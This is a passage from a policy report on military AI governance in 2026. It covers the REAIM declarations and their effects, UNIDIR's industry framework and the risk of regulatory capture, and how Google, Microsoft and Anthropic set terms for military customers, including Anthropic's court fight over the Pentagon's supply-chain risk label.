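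### Whether detail cost support

The text did become more specific about administration. In 2024 governments committed to "engaging in further discussions" on measures such as rigorous testing. Two years later the document specified that testing requirements should go in procurement rules. A parliament could therefore ask its defence minister for a yes or no answer on whether the ministry's rules contain them.

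The text became weaker on the gravest decisions. The new document drops the nuclear clause and the Blueprint's reference to human judgement and control over the use of force. It calls instead for human involvement that is "appropriate" to the circumstances, and for decision-support systems that support human judgement without replacing it. RSIS's *The Uncertain Future of the REAIM Summit* (2026), a commentary from a Singapore research school, finds that the drafters left out three of the Global Commission's five core recommendations: a binding agreement on human control of nuclear weapons, a permanent forum for dialogue and a network of experts.

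Even the practical parts are loosely worded. Many begin with "consider", "encourage" or "explore", and the whole list is an invitation to "all stakeholders, as applicable".

The detail in the 2026 text probably led some governments not to sign. Afina, who advised on the process, told Reuters that some governments were uncomfortable endorsing more concrete policies (Waldersee, 2026, *US, China opt out of joint declaration on AI use in military*). But the detail hardly explains the two most important refusals, by the United States and China. The United States had itself proposed testing, training and auditable records in 2023, and China had refused a vaguer text in 2024 because of a clause that the 2026 text no longer contained.

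Politics explains more of the reluctance to sign. Delegates in A Coruña told Reuters that tension between Washington and its European allies had made some countries hesitant to sign joint agreements. In *Military AI Adoption Is Outpacing Global Cooperation*, Horowitz and Kahn argue that governments unsure of their standing with the great powers avoid statements those powers might oppose. They also note that the American and Chinese delegations were much smaller than in Seoul.

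Procedural delays may explain some of the shortfall on the day, since ten more states endorsed the text later. In the 2025 consultations, officials had complained that endorsement could require clearance from several ministries, and a few said they had first seen the Blueprint at the Seoul summit. Even with these ten, support is well below the 61 states that backed the Blueprint.

The two tracks have almost the same answers to the five questions.

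| Question | Political Declaration | Pathways to Action |
|---|---|---|
| Who is covered? | Endorsing states, 54 at the last confirmed count | 45 endorsing states, with an invitation to companies and researchers |
| What is required? | Ten measures on law, oversight, training, testing and safeguards | Similar measures, plus incident reports and testing rules in procurement |
| Who checks? | Each state, which promises to release "appropriate" information | Each state, which may share information if national security allows |
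| What does a breach cost? | Possible criticism | Possible criticism |
| How easily can a state withdraw? | At any time, without notice | At any time, without notice |

### Looking for effects on national policy

A declaration has changed a government's conduct if the government adopts a policy, review procedure or training course it would not otherwise have adopted. This is hard to show because many armies were already writing rules for AI before the Political Declaration and the REAIM summits.

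The best available evidence comes from Afina, who records that officials at the 2025 consultations said both the Call to Action and the Blueprint had informed national policies and strategies. Some said that REAIM discussions had fed into legal reviews of new weapons, and others credited the summits with involving more parts of government in work on secure data and certification. African governments reported steady progress on strategies for military AI. Many of these strategies dated from 2024 and 2025, which participants attributed to REAIM's 2024 regional consultations.

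These reports are encouraging but weak evidence of REAIM's impact. In discussing that impact, Afina does not name the states concerned or compare their procedures before and after. The officials were describing their own governments' work, often to the hosts who had invited them. South Korea and Spain, which both hosted summits, paid for the study, and UNIDIR (2026) has advised successive host governments. The timing of the African strategies does not prove REAIM's influence either, because governments around the world were writing AI policies in those years, after ChatGPT had made the technology famous and the war in Ukraine had shown what cheap drones could do.

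The report names eight countries whose national AI strategies came up in the consultations: Azerbaijan, Egypt, Ghana, India, Kazakhstan, Kenya, the Philippines and Vietnam. Some are general strategies that may also apply to the armed forces. Only Ghana, Kenya and the Philippines are on Spain's list of states that endorsed the Pathways document. Governments evidently write strategies without endorsing REAIM's texts, though the other five may still have learned from the discussions.

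Having a policy can also lead a state to endorse a document, rather than result from it. Several governments said they had endorsed a REAIM document because it matched a policy they already had, and others gave the lack of a policy as a reason for not endorsing. Suppose 40 of 50 endorsing states had a policy on military AI, compared with 10 of 50 that did not endorse. That gap could appear even if the documents had produced no policies, because states that already had one endorsed more readily. To tell whether the documents had produced policies, a researcher would need to know when each state adopted its policy and what it had planned before the summit.

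The declarations probably did not prompt the best-known national rules on military AI, because most of those rules came first. Legal reviews are the oldest, followed by the American directive on autonomous weapons and the Pentagon's ethical principles. NATO adopted similar principles in 2021, and Britain published its own for military AI in 2022. Britain's 2024 directive on dependable AI came after the Political Declaration and the REAIM summits had begun, but it may only have put the 2022 policy into practice.

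The easiest effect to trace is diplomatic. Within weeks of the Seoul summit, the Netherlands and South Korea took the subject to the UN General Assembly, whose resolutions led to a report by the secretary-general and then to the Geneva exchanges of June 2026. Without REAIM, the UN would probably have been slower to take up military AI as a separate subject. These diplomatic steps are still far from changing how any army trains its officers or tests its drones.

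### Shared expectations and capacity

Supporters believe the declarations can help governments that are only starting to think about military AI. Most states in the 2025 consultations expected to buy such systems from abroad and had little expertise in judging them. An official in a small defence ministry could use the Pathways document to ask a supplier for the test results, the test conditions and the record of incidents. If dozens of buyers asked for the same documents, suppliers would have a reason to prepare them for everyone.

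A request to endorse a document can also push a government to decide which ministry is responsible for military AI. Some states said during the consultations that no ministry had clear responsibility, and that invitations to different ministries had caused friction between them.

When the UN secretary-general asked for views on military AI, 31 member states replied, compared with 73 states in a similar exercise on autonomous weapons. Bruun, Palayer and Boulanin (2026), in *Artificial intelligence and international peace and security*, take this as a sign that governments have more developed positions on autonomous weapons than on military AI.

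The argument that declarations will restrain rivals is weaker. The Dutch defence minister, Ruben Brekelmans, told Reuters that governments face a "prisoner's dilemma". Each fears falling behind if it accepts limits and its adversary does not, although both might be safer if neither rushed. A promise that nobody can check does little to remove this fear. It may work better where neither side gains by cheating. For example, two neighbours whose drones patrol the same border both benefit from a telephone line for reporting malfunctions, and the Pathways document encourages such arrangements. But both neighbours have to take part, and India has not joined Pakistan in endorsing the document.

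### The cost of signing and of ignoring

Critics have attacked the Political Declaration since its launch. A Stop Killer Robots official called it "the most backwards position seen from any state, in years" and an attempt to undermine work on a treaty. On this view, voluntary principles let governments look responsible while avoiding legal limits on their weapons.

The American reversal is the best evidence that states can easily abandon such commitments. No other endorsing state could demand that the United States continue the work on the declaration. Officials in the 2025 consultations worried that, because the REAIM documents are not binding, states can apply whichever parts suit them. They also worried that the texts set the same expectations for a country that builds advanced systems as for one that buys a few.

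However, half of the governments in A Coruña declined to sign, so some evidently expect signing these documents to have consequences. In the consultations, several worried that texts written outside the UN could influence their national positions and international commitments. Others saw the initiative as led by the West and feared double standards, or wanted to save their limited staff and money for talks at the UN. A signature can also embarrass a government later, when a journalist or an ally cites it. These concerns apply mainly to governments that take the commitments seriously, so a government that intends to ignore them has less reason to hesitate before signing.

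### A fourth summit in Nairobi

Kenya will host the next REAIM summit, the first in Africa, in Nairobi on 7 and 8 April 2027. Capital FM's *Kenya to host global military AI summit in Nairobi in 2027* (2026) confirmed in October that the plan still stood. The Standard's *Kenya to host global military AI Summit, a first for Africa* quotes Kenya's envoy, Philip Thigo, promising to "move beyond abstract conversations and focus on implementation". He expects the summit to discuss standards for how governments deal with private technology suppliers.

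Spain's organisers also focused their summit on implementation, but it produced another list for governments to endorse. Harjani thinks Kenya should stop treating a new document as the main goal. He suggests a permanent forum for companies, more training in each region, and working groups that write guidelines on particular problems, as the Political Declaration's groups were meant to do. Horowitz and Kahn also want REAIM to take over some of the declaration's capacity-building, and advise the summits' middle-power hosts not to worry too much about whether the United States and China take part.

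## UNIDIR's framework for companies and the risk of industry capture

The REAIM documents mainly call for government action, but suppliers make many of the decisions that determine how a military AI system behaves. At the A Coruña summit in February 2026, UNIDIR launched a project with the UN human rights office (OHCHR) to write rules for those suppliers. The project is called the Framework of Responsible Industry Behaviour for AI in the Military Domain. Older defence industry codes deal mostly with bribery and companies' own operations. GC REAIM included some advice for industry in its 2025 report, but UNIDIR wants a common baseline that companies help to write.

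### A framework still in the making

UNIDIR launched something closer to a drafting process than the set of guidelines it announced. Its public description, *Framework of Responsible Industry Behaviour for AI in the Military Domain*, calls the guidelines "proposed" and says they will contain voluntary principles and practical advice, based on international law and on existing texts such as the UN Guiding Principles. It does not list any commitments, and it is unclear when a full text will appear.

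UNIDIR names three contributors: Microsoft, Hitachi America and the Japan Defense Technology Foundation. Others chose not to be named publicly. Governments, academics and campaigners are also supposed to take part. Contributors do not have to endorse or follow the framework.

Before the launch, UNIDIR and OHCHR held a closed meeting with companies at the summit. Participants discussed how customers might misuse products, where testing falls short and whether the framework was worth having. The meeting followed the Chatham House Rule, which lets participants reveal what was said but not who said it.

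In 2024 Microsoft helped UNIDIR set up the Roundtable for AI, Security and Ethics, one of the initiatives the framework is meant to build on. It has also helped fund UNIDIR's security and technology programme. These ties do not show that Microsoft has bent the guidelines in its favour, but outsiders cannot easily rule it out while some contributors are anonymous and the discussions are private.

UNIDIR set out its reasons again in October 2026, in *Industry responsibility in developing military AI* (Khotcholava, 2026). Companies make design choices long before an army deploys a system, so governments need a shared account of how responsible companies behave. Even if no company formally signed up, a procurement official could copy its guidelines into a contract.

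As it stands, the framework would apply only to companies that chose to follow it. UNIDIR has described no body to check compliance and no penalty for a breach, and a company could drop the guidelines at any time. Criminal law already covers the worst conduct by suppliers, but that conduct is very different from a careless choice of training data. In 2005, for example, a Dutch court convicted the businessman Frans van Anraat of complicity in war crimes for selling Iraq the chemicals it used to make mustard gas.

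### What companies could promise at each stage

UNIDIR lists design, data, testing, deployment and later support as stages at which a company's decisions affect the risk of harm. *Collaboration without over-reliance*, by SIPRI researchers Bruun and Goussac (2026), identifies decisions that affect whether an army can use a system lawfully. These include the threshold at which software classifies something as a target, how much autonomy the system has, which data the company trains it on, and whether its tests resemble the conditions of war. A framework could turn these into promises like the following.

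| Stage | Possible promise | What an outsider could check |
|---|---|---|
| Design | Record who set the threshold for marking a target, and why | Very little, unless a court or parliament obtains the record |
| Data | Train on images from the regions where the customer expects to fight | Whether the company publishes a summary of its data, but not whether the summary is accurate |
| Testing | Have an independent laboratory test every major version | Which laboratory did the work, but usually not the results |
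| Deployment | Supply a manual that states where the system is untested, and train its users | The manual, if the customer lets the company publish it |
| Support | Warn all customers of a serious fault within 14 days | Whether customers received the same warning, if they are free to compare notes |

An investor or journalist could usually find out whether a company has a procedure, but not whether it worked. Even a truthful summary of training data can mislead. A company might report a million training images from 40 countries when only 200 of those images show the country where its customer is at war. Readers of the summary would not learn this, though an inspector with access to the images could discover it in an afternoon.

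The buyer can check a system much more thoroughly than the public can, because it can demand records and run its own trials before it pays. But an army that finds a fault has little reason to announce it, especially if it has already used the system in combat. Promises about support are a partial exception. If a supplier warns only its largest customer about a fault, other customers allied with that buyer may eventually hear about it.

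A company could keep every promise in the table and still see its product used unlawfully. Bruun and Goussac point out that design cannot guarantee compliance with IHL, which also depends on where an army uses a system and how well the operators understand it. For example, a company can warn in its manual against using the software in cities, but a commander may use it there anyway.

### Confidence on a targeting screen

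A treaty could leave out a lot, including how a supplier's software displays confidence. Suppose targeting software has marked 100 vehicles as military, 40 with a confidence score of 95% and 60 with a score of 70%. If the scores are accurate, 2 of the first group and 18 of the second are civilian, so the list contains 20 mistakes. An officer has time to check 60 vehicles carefully against other intelligence before approving strikes. Assume that these checks catch every mistake and that the officer approves the other 40 vehicles unchecked.

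If the supplier shows the scores, the officer can check the 60 doubtful vehicles and catch 18 of the mistakes, leaving 2. If the supplier draws the same red box round every vehicle, the officer has to choose which ones to check more or less at random. With the same software and the same amount of time, an average of 8 mistakes then get through.

The supplier could also hide anything that scores below 90%. That would remove 18 of the 20 mistakes without any checking, but also 42 real military vehicles, more than half of those on the list. Under the law of war, a commander is responsible for deciding how many missed targets to accept to reduce civilian deaths, but here an engineer may have made that decision months earlier by choosing a default setting.

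Showing a score helps only if it matches how often the system is right. If vehicles marked 95% are really military only 80% of the time, the 40 that the officer doesn't check include 8 mistakes, and the score gives the officer a reason to trust them. A supplier would have to compare its scores with known results in the conditions where the customer will fight, and do so again after updates.

A treaty requiring human judgement over each attack would probably permit all of these screens, since an officer approves every strike. It would require the attacking state to take precautions but let that state decide how. The state could specify the display in its contract, but only if its officials thought to ask, and they have less chance to do so when they buy a finished product. SIPRI has warned that off-the-shelf systems are quicker to acquire but give an army less control over design and testing.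 Industry guidelines could help by recommending that suppliers show calibrated scores, or at least let the customer choose the threshold.

### How advice becomes influence

Suppose UNIDIR's drafters considered a rule that targeting screens must show confidence scores, and a company told them that scores would overload operators in combat. The company might be right, but it might also want to avoid redesigning a product it has already sold to six armies. Officials who had never tested the screens with and without scores could not tell whether the claim was true, and the easiest course would be to require scores only "where appropriate". The company would have weakened the rule by answering a technical question, without lobbying in the usual sense, and the officials would still have made the decision themselves.

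SIPRI described this kind of danger on 26 November 2026, the week after the Geneva review conference. Its researchers Alexander Blanchard and Laura Bruun warned of a form of regulatory capture in which companies' participation becomes undue influence over policies, norms and standards. Economists usually apply the term to an agency that comes to serve the industry it regulates. *How Do AI Companies Fine-Tune Policy?* (Wei, Ezell and colleagues, 2024) defines it as industry co-opting regulation "to prioritize private over public welfare". International talks on military AI have no regulator to capture yet, so companies would exert their influence earlier, while governments are still defining the problem.

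Wei and colleagues interviewed 17 experts on American AI policy about how companies gain influence. Fifteen mentioned agenda-setting, or shaping which problems officials discuss and how officials frame them, while fewer mentioned direct advocacy. The interviews covered experts' opinions about general-purpose AI in the United States, so they do not show how often capture happens. But agenda-setting is a plausible risk in Geneva, where states have not yet agreed on what they want from their talks on military AI.

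Governments have asked companies to take part. In 2024 the UN General Assembly asked the secretary-general to collect industry's views on military AI, and the Pathways document urges states to work more closely with companies to put principles into practice. States also insist that decisions on governance "should remain the sole prerogative of states". Blanchard and Bruun reply that a government can keep the formal power to decide and still not decide independently.

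A defence ministry may also want no stricter rules than its supplier does, although the usual picture of capture assumes that the government wants stricter ones. The ministry is the customer, it often wants the product quickly, and strict rules would bind its own troops. *Big AI's Regulatory Capture* (Birhane, Angius and colleagues, 2026), a study of AI policy in general, uses the phrase "government complicity" in its subtitle. Where a ministry and its supplier both prefer a vague rule, better-informed officials will not be enough to produce a precise one, and pressure would have to come from parliaments, courts or other states.

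### Which companies have a say

Blanchard and Bruun based their warning on a new SIPRI report, *Mapping the Military Artificial Intelligence Industry*. They say private firms dominate the development of military AI and sometimes use it themselves. Some firms already take part in the policy talks.

These firms do not all want the same rules. Bruun and Goussac distinguish between established arms makers, defence start-ups, "neo-primes" (newer firms that compete for large military contracts), big technology companies and developers of general-purpose AI models. PAX and Privacy International's *When algorithms go to war* adds chip and networking companies, such as Nvidia and Cisco, and describes the technology and arms industries as merging.

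A strict testing rule would affect these firms differently. Using up about 3,000 loitering munitions to demonstrate a low failure rate would cost some $60 million. That is less than a thousandth of Lockheed Martin's yearly sales, but six times those of a start-up with $10 million in sales. The large company might welcome the rule because it would keep small rivals out, while the start-up might call it impossible. A company that sells only cloud storage might support the rule as long as it didn't cover cloud storage. Officials who heard from only one of the three would get a distorted idea of what industry as a whole can accept.

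Some companies already have influence at home. *The Business of Military AI*, a study by the Brennan Center for Justice, an American legal think tank, reports that industry leaders are taking on a larger role in US policy on buying, testing and overseeing technologies in which they have a financial stake. It singles out the data company Palantir and the drone maker Anduril for increasing their share of defence revenue faster than most comparable contractors. American officials may therefore arrive at international meetings with views that suppliers helped to form.

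Companies' technical knowledge does not make them experts in the law. Bruun and Goussac found that the websites and recruitment pages of firms including Anduril, Palantir, Helsing, Anthropic, BAE Systems and Lockheed Martin hardly mention international humanitarian law (IHL). This is only indirect evidence, since a large arms maker may employ specialist lawyers without advertising it. A start-up with 30 engineers probably has no such lawyers, and so would lack the legal expertise to turn the rule on proportionate attacks into code if a government asked it to.

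### Keeping officials independent

Blanchard and Bruun want governments to work with companies, not exclude them, but from a position of "informed authority", in which states set the terms on which companies take part and know enough to judge their technical input. In the confidence-score dispute, a ministry with informed authority could test both screens on a few dozen officers in an exercise and count the mistakes, instead of relying on the word of the company or its critics.

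Bruun and Goussac had already suggested ways to build this kind of capacity in May, when they wrote about the related danger of trusting suppliers to make weapons lawful. They want states to verify suppliers' claims through independent tests, done in-house or by a trusted third party, and through their own legal reviews. They also want contracts to oblige suppliers to disclose information relevant to IHL. In its February 2026 report on procurement, SIPRI also recommended that states publish what they expect of suppliers. A published list would let a company object publicly and make it easier for others to notice if a requirement was later dropped.

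All this costs money and requires engineers whom the same companies want to hire. Governments that buy their military AI from abroad could share a test centre with their neighbours, but they would have to let foreign engineers examine equipment their own troops use.

UNIDIR could reduce the risk in its own project more easily. It could publish each draft and the comments it receives, naming the contributors except in exceptional cases. It could also ask contributors to declare which of their products a proposed guideline would affect. Some companies would say less in public than in private, where they can admit to faults. SIPRI itself invited companies to a closed dialogue with defence ministries, the Red Cross and NATO in September 2026, and plans to use its project to develop recommendations for states (SIPRI, 2026). A sensible compromise would be to keep discussion of faults private but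 publish any proposed change to the wording.

### The case for writing rules with industry

Many governments think rules written without companies would fail. They told the UN secretary-general that commercial firms build and maintain much of the technology, so involving these firms helps keep rules technically realistic and put them into practice. UNIDIR likewise calls companies' participation critical to the framework's usefulness. For example, an official who has never built a targeting system might demand an explanation for every recommendation in a form no neural network can provide. Suppliers would then either ignore the demand or generate text that only sounded like an explanation. A voluntary code also needs willing companies, because nobody can make them follow it.

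The chemical industry provides the best historical support for this view. Its representatives advised the governments that negotiated the 1993 Chemical Weapons Convention, and chemical plants hosted trial inspections to test what inspectors could see without exposing trade secrets. The result was a binding ban under which international inspectors visit commercial factories. Companies can therefore help to write strict rules, but most of those companies earned nothing from chemical weapons and wanted to protect the reputation of their ordinary products. Microsoft, which earns most of its money from civilians, is in a somewhat similar position, unlike Anduril, whose business is selling weapons and other military systems.

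Governments took the opposite approach to tobacco. The World Health Organization's 2003 treaty on tobacco control obliges its members to protect their health policies from the industry's commercial interests. Governments could keep cigarette makers at a distance because the harm was well understood and health officials could measure it without the industry's help. For military AI, governments need companies to help them measure the harm, at least until they can run their own tests.

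The case for involving companies is therefore strong for providing information and much weaker for drafting. Researchers can listen to developers and then write guidance for them, as Nadibaidze and Bode (2026) did with a toolkit for policymakers, developers and users in *Strengthening Human Agency in the Military Domain*. A supplier can explain what a confidence score measures and what it would cost to display one, but it has no special claim to decide how many mistaken strikes are acceptable.

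## Company terms of use: Google, Microsoft and Anthropic

UNIDIR's framework is unfinished, but companies already set some rules for military customers. In 2018 Google promised not to build AI for weapons, but it has since dropped that promise. Microsoft forbids customers to use its cloud for mass surveillance of civilians, and has enforced this rule against an Israeli military unit. Anthropic put two limits into the terms on which the Pentagon used its AI model, Claude, and the Pentagon has cut the company off for refusing to give them up.

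### Google's weapons pledge

In 2017 Google began labelling objects in drone video for Project Maven, the Pentagon programme that led to the Maven Smart System. About 4,000 employees signed a protest letter the following spring, and around a dozen resigned. Google decided not to renew the contract. In June 2018 its chief executive, Sundar Pichai, published AI principles that listed applications the company would not pursue, including weapons, other technology whose principal purpose was to injure people, and surveillance that violated internationally accepted norms.

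That October, Google withdrew from the bidding for a Pentagon cloud contract worth up to $10 billion, partly because it could not be sure the work would fit its principles. The Pentagon lost little from Google's pledge, since Palantir and other companies kept working on Maven.

The words "principal purpose" also meant that Google could sell cloud storage to an army without breaking the pledge, because the same service can hold target lists or invoices. ESG Investor's *Investors at War with Tech Firms on AI* describes Project Nimbus, a $1.2 billion deal to supply the Israeli government and military, and reports that Google fired employees who protested against it.

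Google deleted the list on 4 February 2025. Two senior executives, Demis Hassabis and James Manyika, wrote in a blog post that countries were competing to lead in AI as geopolitics became more complex. They thought democracies should lead, and that companies and governments with shared values should work together to build AI that supports national security. In its new principles, Google promises human oversight, due diligence and respect for widely accepted principles of international law and human rights.

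These reasons explain why Google wanted more military work, but not why it had to remove the whole list. It could have kept the ban and made an exception for democratic governments or defensive systems. The new text is also much harder to violate because it does not rule out any particular product.

Zevin Asset Management, an American investor, responded with a shareholder resolution asking Google's parent company, Alphabet, to evaluate how it checks whether customers' surveillance, censorship or military uses contribute to human rights harm in conflict zones. The resolution failed. It could hardly have passed without the support of founders Larry Page and Sergey Brin, whose special shares give them just over half the votes. If they control 51% of the votes and oppose a resolution that gets 20% overall, about 41% of the other votes support it.

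Employees also lost influence at Google. Their protest in 2018 ended a contract and led to the pledge, but in spring 2026 Google signed a new military deal despite a DeepMind researcher's proposal for contract limits.

### Microsoft and the Israeli phone recordings

On 6 August 2025 the Guardian, +972 Magazine and the Hebrew news site Local Call reported that Unit 8200, Israel's signals intelligence agency, was using Microsoft's Azure cloud to store recordings of millions of phone calls made by Palestinians in Gaza and the West Bank. Intelligence sources told the reporters that officers had used the recordings to prepare air strikes. According to leaked documents, Microsoft's Dutch data centres held 11,500 terabytes of Israeli military data, equivalent to about 200 million hours of audio.

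Microsoft had reviewed its work for the Israeli military three months earlier. In May it announced that it had found no evidence that anyone had used its technology to target or harm people in Gaza. In the same statement, it acknowledged that it could not see how customers used its software on their own servers and devices.

After the August report, Microsoft hired the law firm Covington & Burling for a second review. On 25 September its president, Brad Smith, told staff that the review had found evidence supporting parts of the reporting, including the Israeli defence ministry's use of AI services and of storage in the Netherlands. Microsoft disabled some cloud storage and AI services for one unit of the ministry. It continued its other work for Israel, including cybersecurity.

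Because Microsoft promises its customers privacy, the reviewers worked from its own business records, such as accounts, emails and internal messages, and did not open the customer's files. A cloud company's records can show how much storage a customer rents, where it is and which AI services the customer pays for, but usually not what is in the files. The same 11,500 terabytes could hold nearly six million hours of high-definition video at two gigabytes an hour. A bill for speech transcription would make phone recordings more likely, but it would not show who was speaking or whether an officer later chose a target from the transcript.

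Microsoft could enforce its terms without a court because it ran the servers and could switch services off. But it could not stop the surveillance. The Guardian reported that the unit moved the data out of the Netherlands within days of the first article, and that intelligence sources expected the data to go to Amazon's cloud.

### What press, staff and shareholders contributed

Press reporting probably contributed most to Microsoft's change of decision. The company found no evidence of harm in May but acted within seven weeks of the August article, which contained new information. Smith thanked the Guardian and acknowledged that its reporters had used sources Microsoft could not reach.

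Staff had raised the issue first. No Azure for Apartheid, a group of current and former employees, had campaigned since 2024, interrupted company events and, in late August 2025, occupied Smith's office. Microsoft fired several of those involved. The campaign helped bring about the May review, which changed little. Employees may have had more effect as sources, because the journalists relied partly on leaked company documents and interviews with people inside Microsoft.

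Shareholders are the hardest group to credit with Microsoft's decision to disable the services. More than 60 of them had filed a resolution that summer asking the company to report on how well its human rights checks worked. The vote cannot have caused the decision, because it took place at the annual meeting on 5 December, ten weeks after Microsoft disabled the services. At most, the prospect of the vote gave directors a reason to settle the matter beforehand. The resolution failed, as did a related one that Norway's oil fund had said it would support.

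Investors have had even less success at Amazon. For five years running, Investor Advocates for Social Justice has supported a resolution there on checking customers. Its programme director, Aaron Acosta, told ESG Investor that the company never agreed to a meeting.

### The limits Anthropic would not drop

American defence and intelligence agencies have used Claude since 2024, and in July 2025 the Pentagon awarded Anthropic a two-year agreement worth up to $200 million. Anthropic had relaxed its usual terms for this work to permit uses including foreign intelligence analysis and offensive cyber operations. It kept two bans, on lethal autonomous warfare and mass surveillance of Americans. The U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026) describes what happened next.

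In autumn 2025 the Pentagon asked Anthropic to accept "all lawful uses" of Claude. In January 2026 Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth ordered similar wording in every Pentagon contract for AI services. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, defended keeping the company's bans on autonomous warfare and surveillance. He said Claude was not yet reliable enough for autonomous warfare, where a mistake could be grave, and argued that AI makes possible kinds of surveillance that existing law was not written to address. A more reliable model could remove the first objection, but the second would remain until Congress changed the law.

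Hegseth met Amodei on 24 February and called Anthropic's concerns understandable, but gave the company three days to accept. If it refused, the Pentagon would either label it a supply-chain risk or invoke the Defense Production Act, which lets the government compel companies to supply what national defence needs. These threats are hard to reconcile, because together they imply that Anthropic is both a danger to national security and essential to it.

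Anthropic refused on 26 February. The next day President Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using the company's technology, and Hegseth announced that no military contractor could do business with Anthropic. Hegseth made the formal designation on 3 March. A day later the Pentagon's negotiator, Under Secretary Emil Michael, wrote to Amodei that the two sides were "very close" to a deal.

Anthropic was even less able than Microsoft to police its terms. It could not see the Pentagon's prompts, and it could not alter or shut down a model once the Pentagon or a contractor had installed it. Government versions of Claude recorded risk scores for prompts, but Anthropic had no access to the scores. If an officer had used Claude for a banned purpose, the company would probably have learned of it only from a leak or from the Pentagon.

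The Pentagon nevertheless worried that Anthropic would interfere. Michael cited an Anthropic executive's question to a software contractor about Claude's use in a military operation. Amodei had already told the Pentagon that the company did not object to that use, and there is no evidence that Anthropic tried to stop it. Michael also objected to a December 2025 offer in which, by his account, Anthropic would have considered exceptions to its two bans if officials called to ask in real time. That arrangement would be a serious problem for a commander with minutes to act.

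### Two laws and two courts

The Pentagon relied on two laws that let officials keep a risky supplier out of sensitive government systems. Anthropic had to challenge them in different courts.

| | 10 U.S.C. § 3252, from 2010 | 41 U.S.C. § 4713, from 2018 |
|---|---|---|
| What counts as a risk? | An "adversary" may sabotage or "otherwise subvert" a national security system | Sabotage, malicious functions, data extraction or acts that "otherwise manipulate" a system |
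| Which court heard the case? | A federal trial court in California | The federal appeals court in Washington, DC |
| What did it decide? | The designation was unlawful (27 August 2026) | The designation was lawful, by two votes to one (25 September 2026) |

In California, Judge Rita Lin ruled that the government had violated the First Amendment by punishing Anthropic for its public criticism. Officials had praised Claude for two years while the same limits were in force, and raised a supply-chain risk only after the dispute became public. The judge also held that the government had violated Anthropic's right to due process by acting without giving the company notice or a chance to respond.

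Lin then concluded that the 2010 law was aimed at "covert acts or hacks, not overt, public positions regarding contract terms". The Pentagon had also skipped required steps. Hegseth had to explain why milder measures would not work, but the record contained only a bare statement that none was available. The rules called for a risk assessment by the intelligence under secretary, but Michael, who was negotiating with Anthropic at the time, wrote it instead.

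The Pentagon's account of the danger changed during the case. Michael first warned that Anthropic might shut Claude off during an operation. After the company presented evidence that it could not reach installed models, the government argued that Anthropic might tamper with a future version. Lin replied that the Pentagon and its contractors test each new model before they use it.

Such tests can miss a rare hidden fault, but any supplier's model could have one. The government conceded that Claude was no riskier than other AI models whose workings nobody fully understands. In the government's view, Anthropic differed from other suppliers because officials did not trust the company.

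The Washington judges were more willing to accept that judgement. In April they refused to suspend the designation while the case went on. They weighed a "relatively contained risk of financial harm to a single private company" against judges managing the military's supply of AI during a war, according to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*. Bloomberg Government's *Appeals Court Skeptical Anthropic Can Block US Supply-Risk Label* reported that at the hearing in May, Judge Gregory Katsas said the model was still unpredictable and Judge Neomi Rao called it a "fundamental black box".

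Katsas wrote the September opinion, which Rao joined. The case depended largely on whether the 2018 law requires bad intent. Anthropic argued that Congress had hostile states and similar actors in mind. The majority read "manipulate" as skilfully arranging or controlling something and "deny" as declining to allow it, neither of which requires a bad motive. It focused on "*what* Anthropic does, not *why* Anthropic does it", as quoted in *D.C. Circuit’s Anthropic Decision Expands the Range of Activities* (2026) by CCIA, a technology trade group that supported Anthropic in court. The majority also held that the Pentagon had "ample support" for its view that continuing to use Claude posed a risk, according to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026).

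Judge Karen LeCraft Henderson dissented, reading the same list of verbs and the law's history as referring to deliberate subversion by deceptive means. She warned that under the majority's reading, any contractor willing and able to enforce limits the Pentagon finds unreasonable becomes a supply-chain risk.

That reading could apply far beyond Anthropic. A drone maker that locks its software to stop customers from removing a fail-safe also controls how its product works and forbids some uses. The Pentagon would still have to find that the lock is a risk to national security, but it would not have to show that the maker meant harm.

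Both decisions can stand because the courts ruled on separate laws. The 2018 designation lets the Pentagon keep Claude out of its own information systems and out of the work contractors do on them. It does not support Hegseth's order that military contractors stop all business with Anthropic, and the government conceded in California that no law did.

On 13 October Anthropic asked the full Washington appeals court for a rehearing. Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Seeks D.C. Circuit Rehearing on Pentagon Label* (2026) quotes Anthropic's argument that the ruling gives the defense secretary "virtually unchecked power" over contractors. Former CIA director Leon Panetta was among those who backed the request, according to Law360's *Catholic Scholars, Ex-Nat'l Security Officials Back Anthropic*.

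By 20 November, the full court had not decided whether to rehear the case. In *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic's Case Next?*, Morse (2026) predicted that day that it probably would, citing three major cases since 2018 in which the court reversed earlier rulings for the executive. Three cases are a small sample, and agreeing to rehear a case does not determine who wins.

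### What rival suppliers accepted

Hegseth told Anthropic in February that the Pentagon could choose from many suppliers that had never raised such concerns. OpenAI announced its own deal within hours of the break. Its published terms allow the Pentagon to use its models for all lawful purposes, but the models may not independently direct autonomous weapons where law, regulation or Pentagon policy requires human control.

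This limit depends on rules that the Pentagon, as the customer, can partly rewrite. Directive 3000.09 does not require a person to approve each target, and the Pentagon can change it without asking OpenAI. Anthropic's ban would have applied whatever the directive said.

OpenAI argued that its agreement had stronger safeguards than earlier ones. It would keep running its own safety software and supply its models only through the cloud, not for installation on weapons. Amodei, whose company competes with OpenAI and had just lost the customer, called the arrangement "safety theater" in an internal memo that later leaked. Outsiders cannot settle the dispute without seeing how the safeguards work on classified networks. If they work as OpenAI described, OpenAI has a technical control that Anthropic lacked, although its written promise is weaker.

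### Should elected officials set the limits?

The administration argued mainly on democratic grounds. Trump wrote that decisions on how the military fights belong to the commander-in-chief, and Hegseth objected to "unelected tech executives" making them. Voters can remove a president but have no say over who runs Anthropic. If each supplier wrote its own terms, an army might also have to follow one set of rules for its maps and another for its drones.

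In *AFPI Responds to Federal Court's Ruling*, Thayer (2026) makes a more practical argument on behalf of the America First Policy Institute, a think tank aligned with Trump. Thayer accepts that a company may criticise the government or decline its business, but objects to a supplier selling the military something critical and then keeping control over lawful uses of it, because commanders cannot be sure it will work when they need it.

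In the statement refusing Hegseth's terms, Amodei wrote that the Pentagon, not private companies, makes military decisions. Anthropic also offered to help the Pentagon move to another supplier. Lin stressed that the Pentagon could choose any AI company. If the government can buy elsewhere, a company's terms limit only what that company sells.

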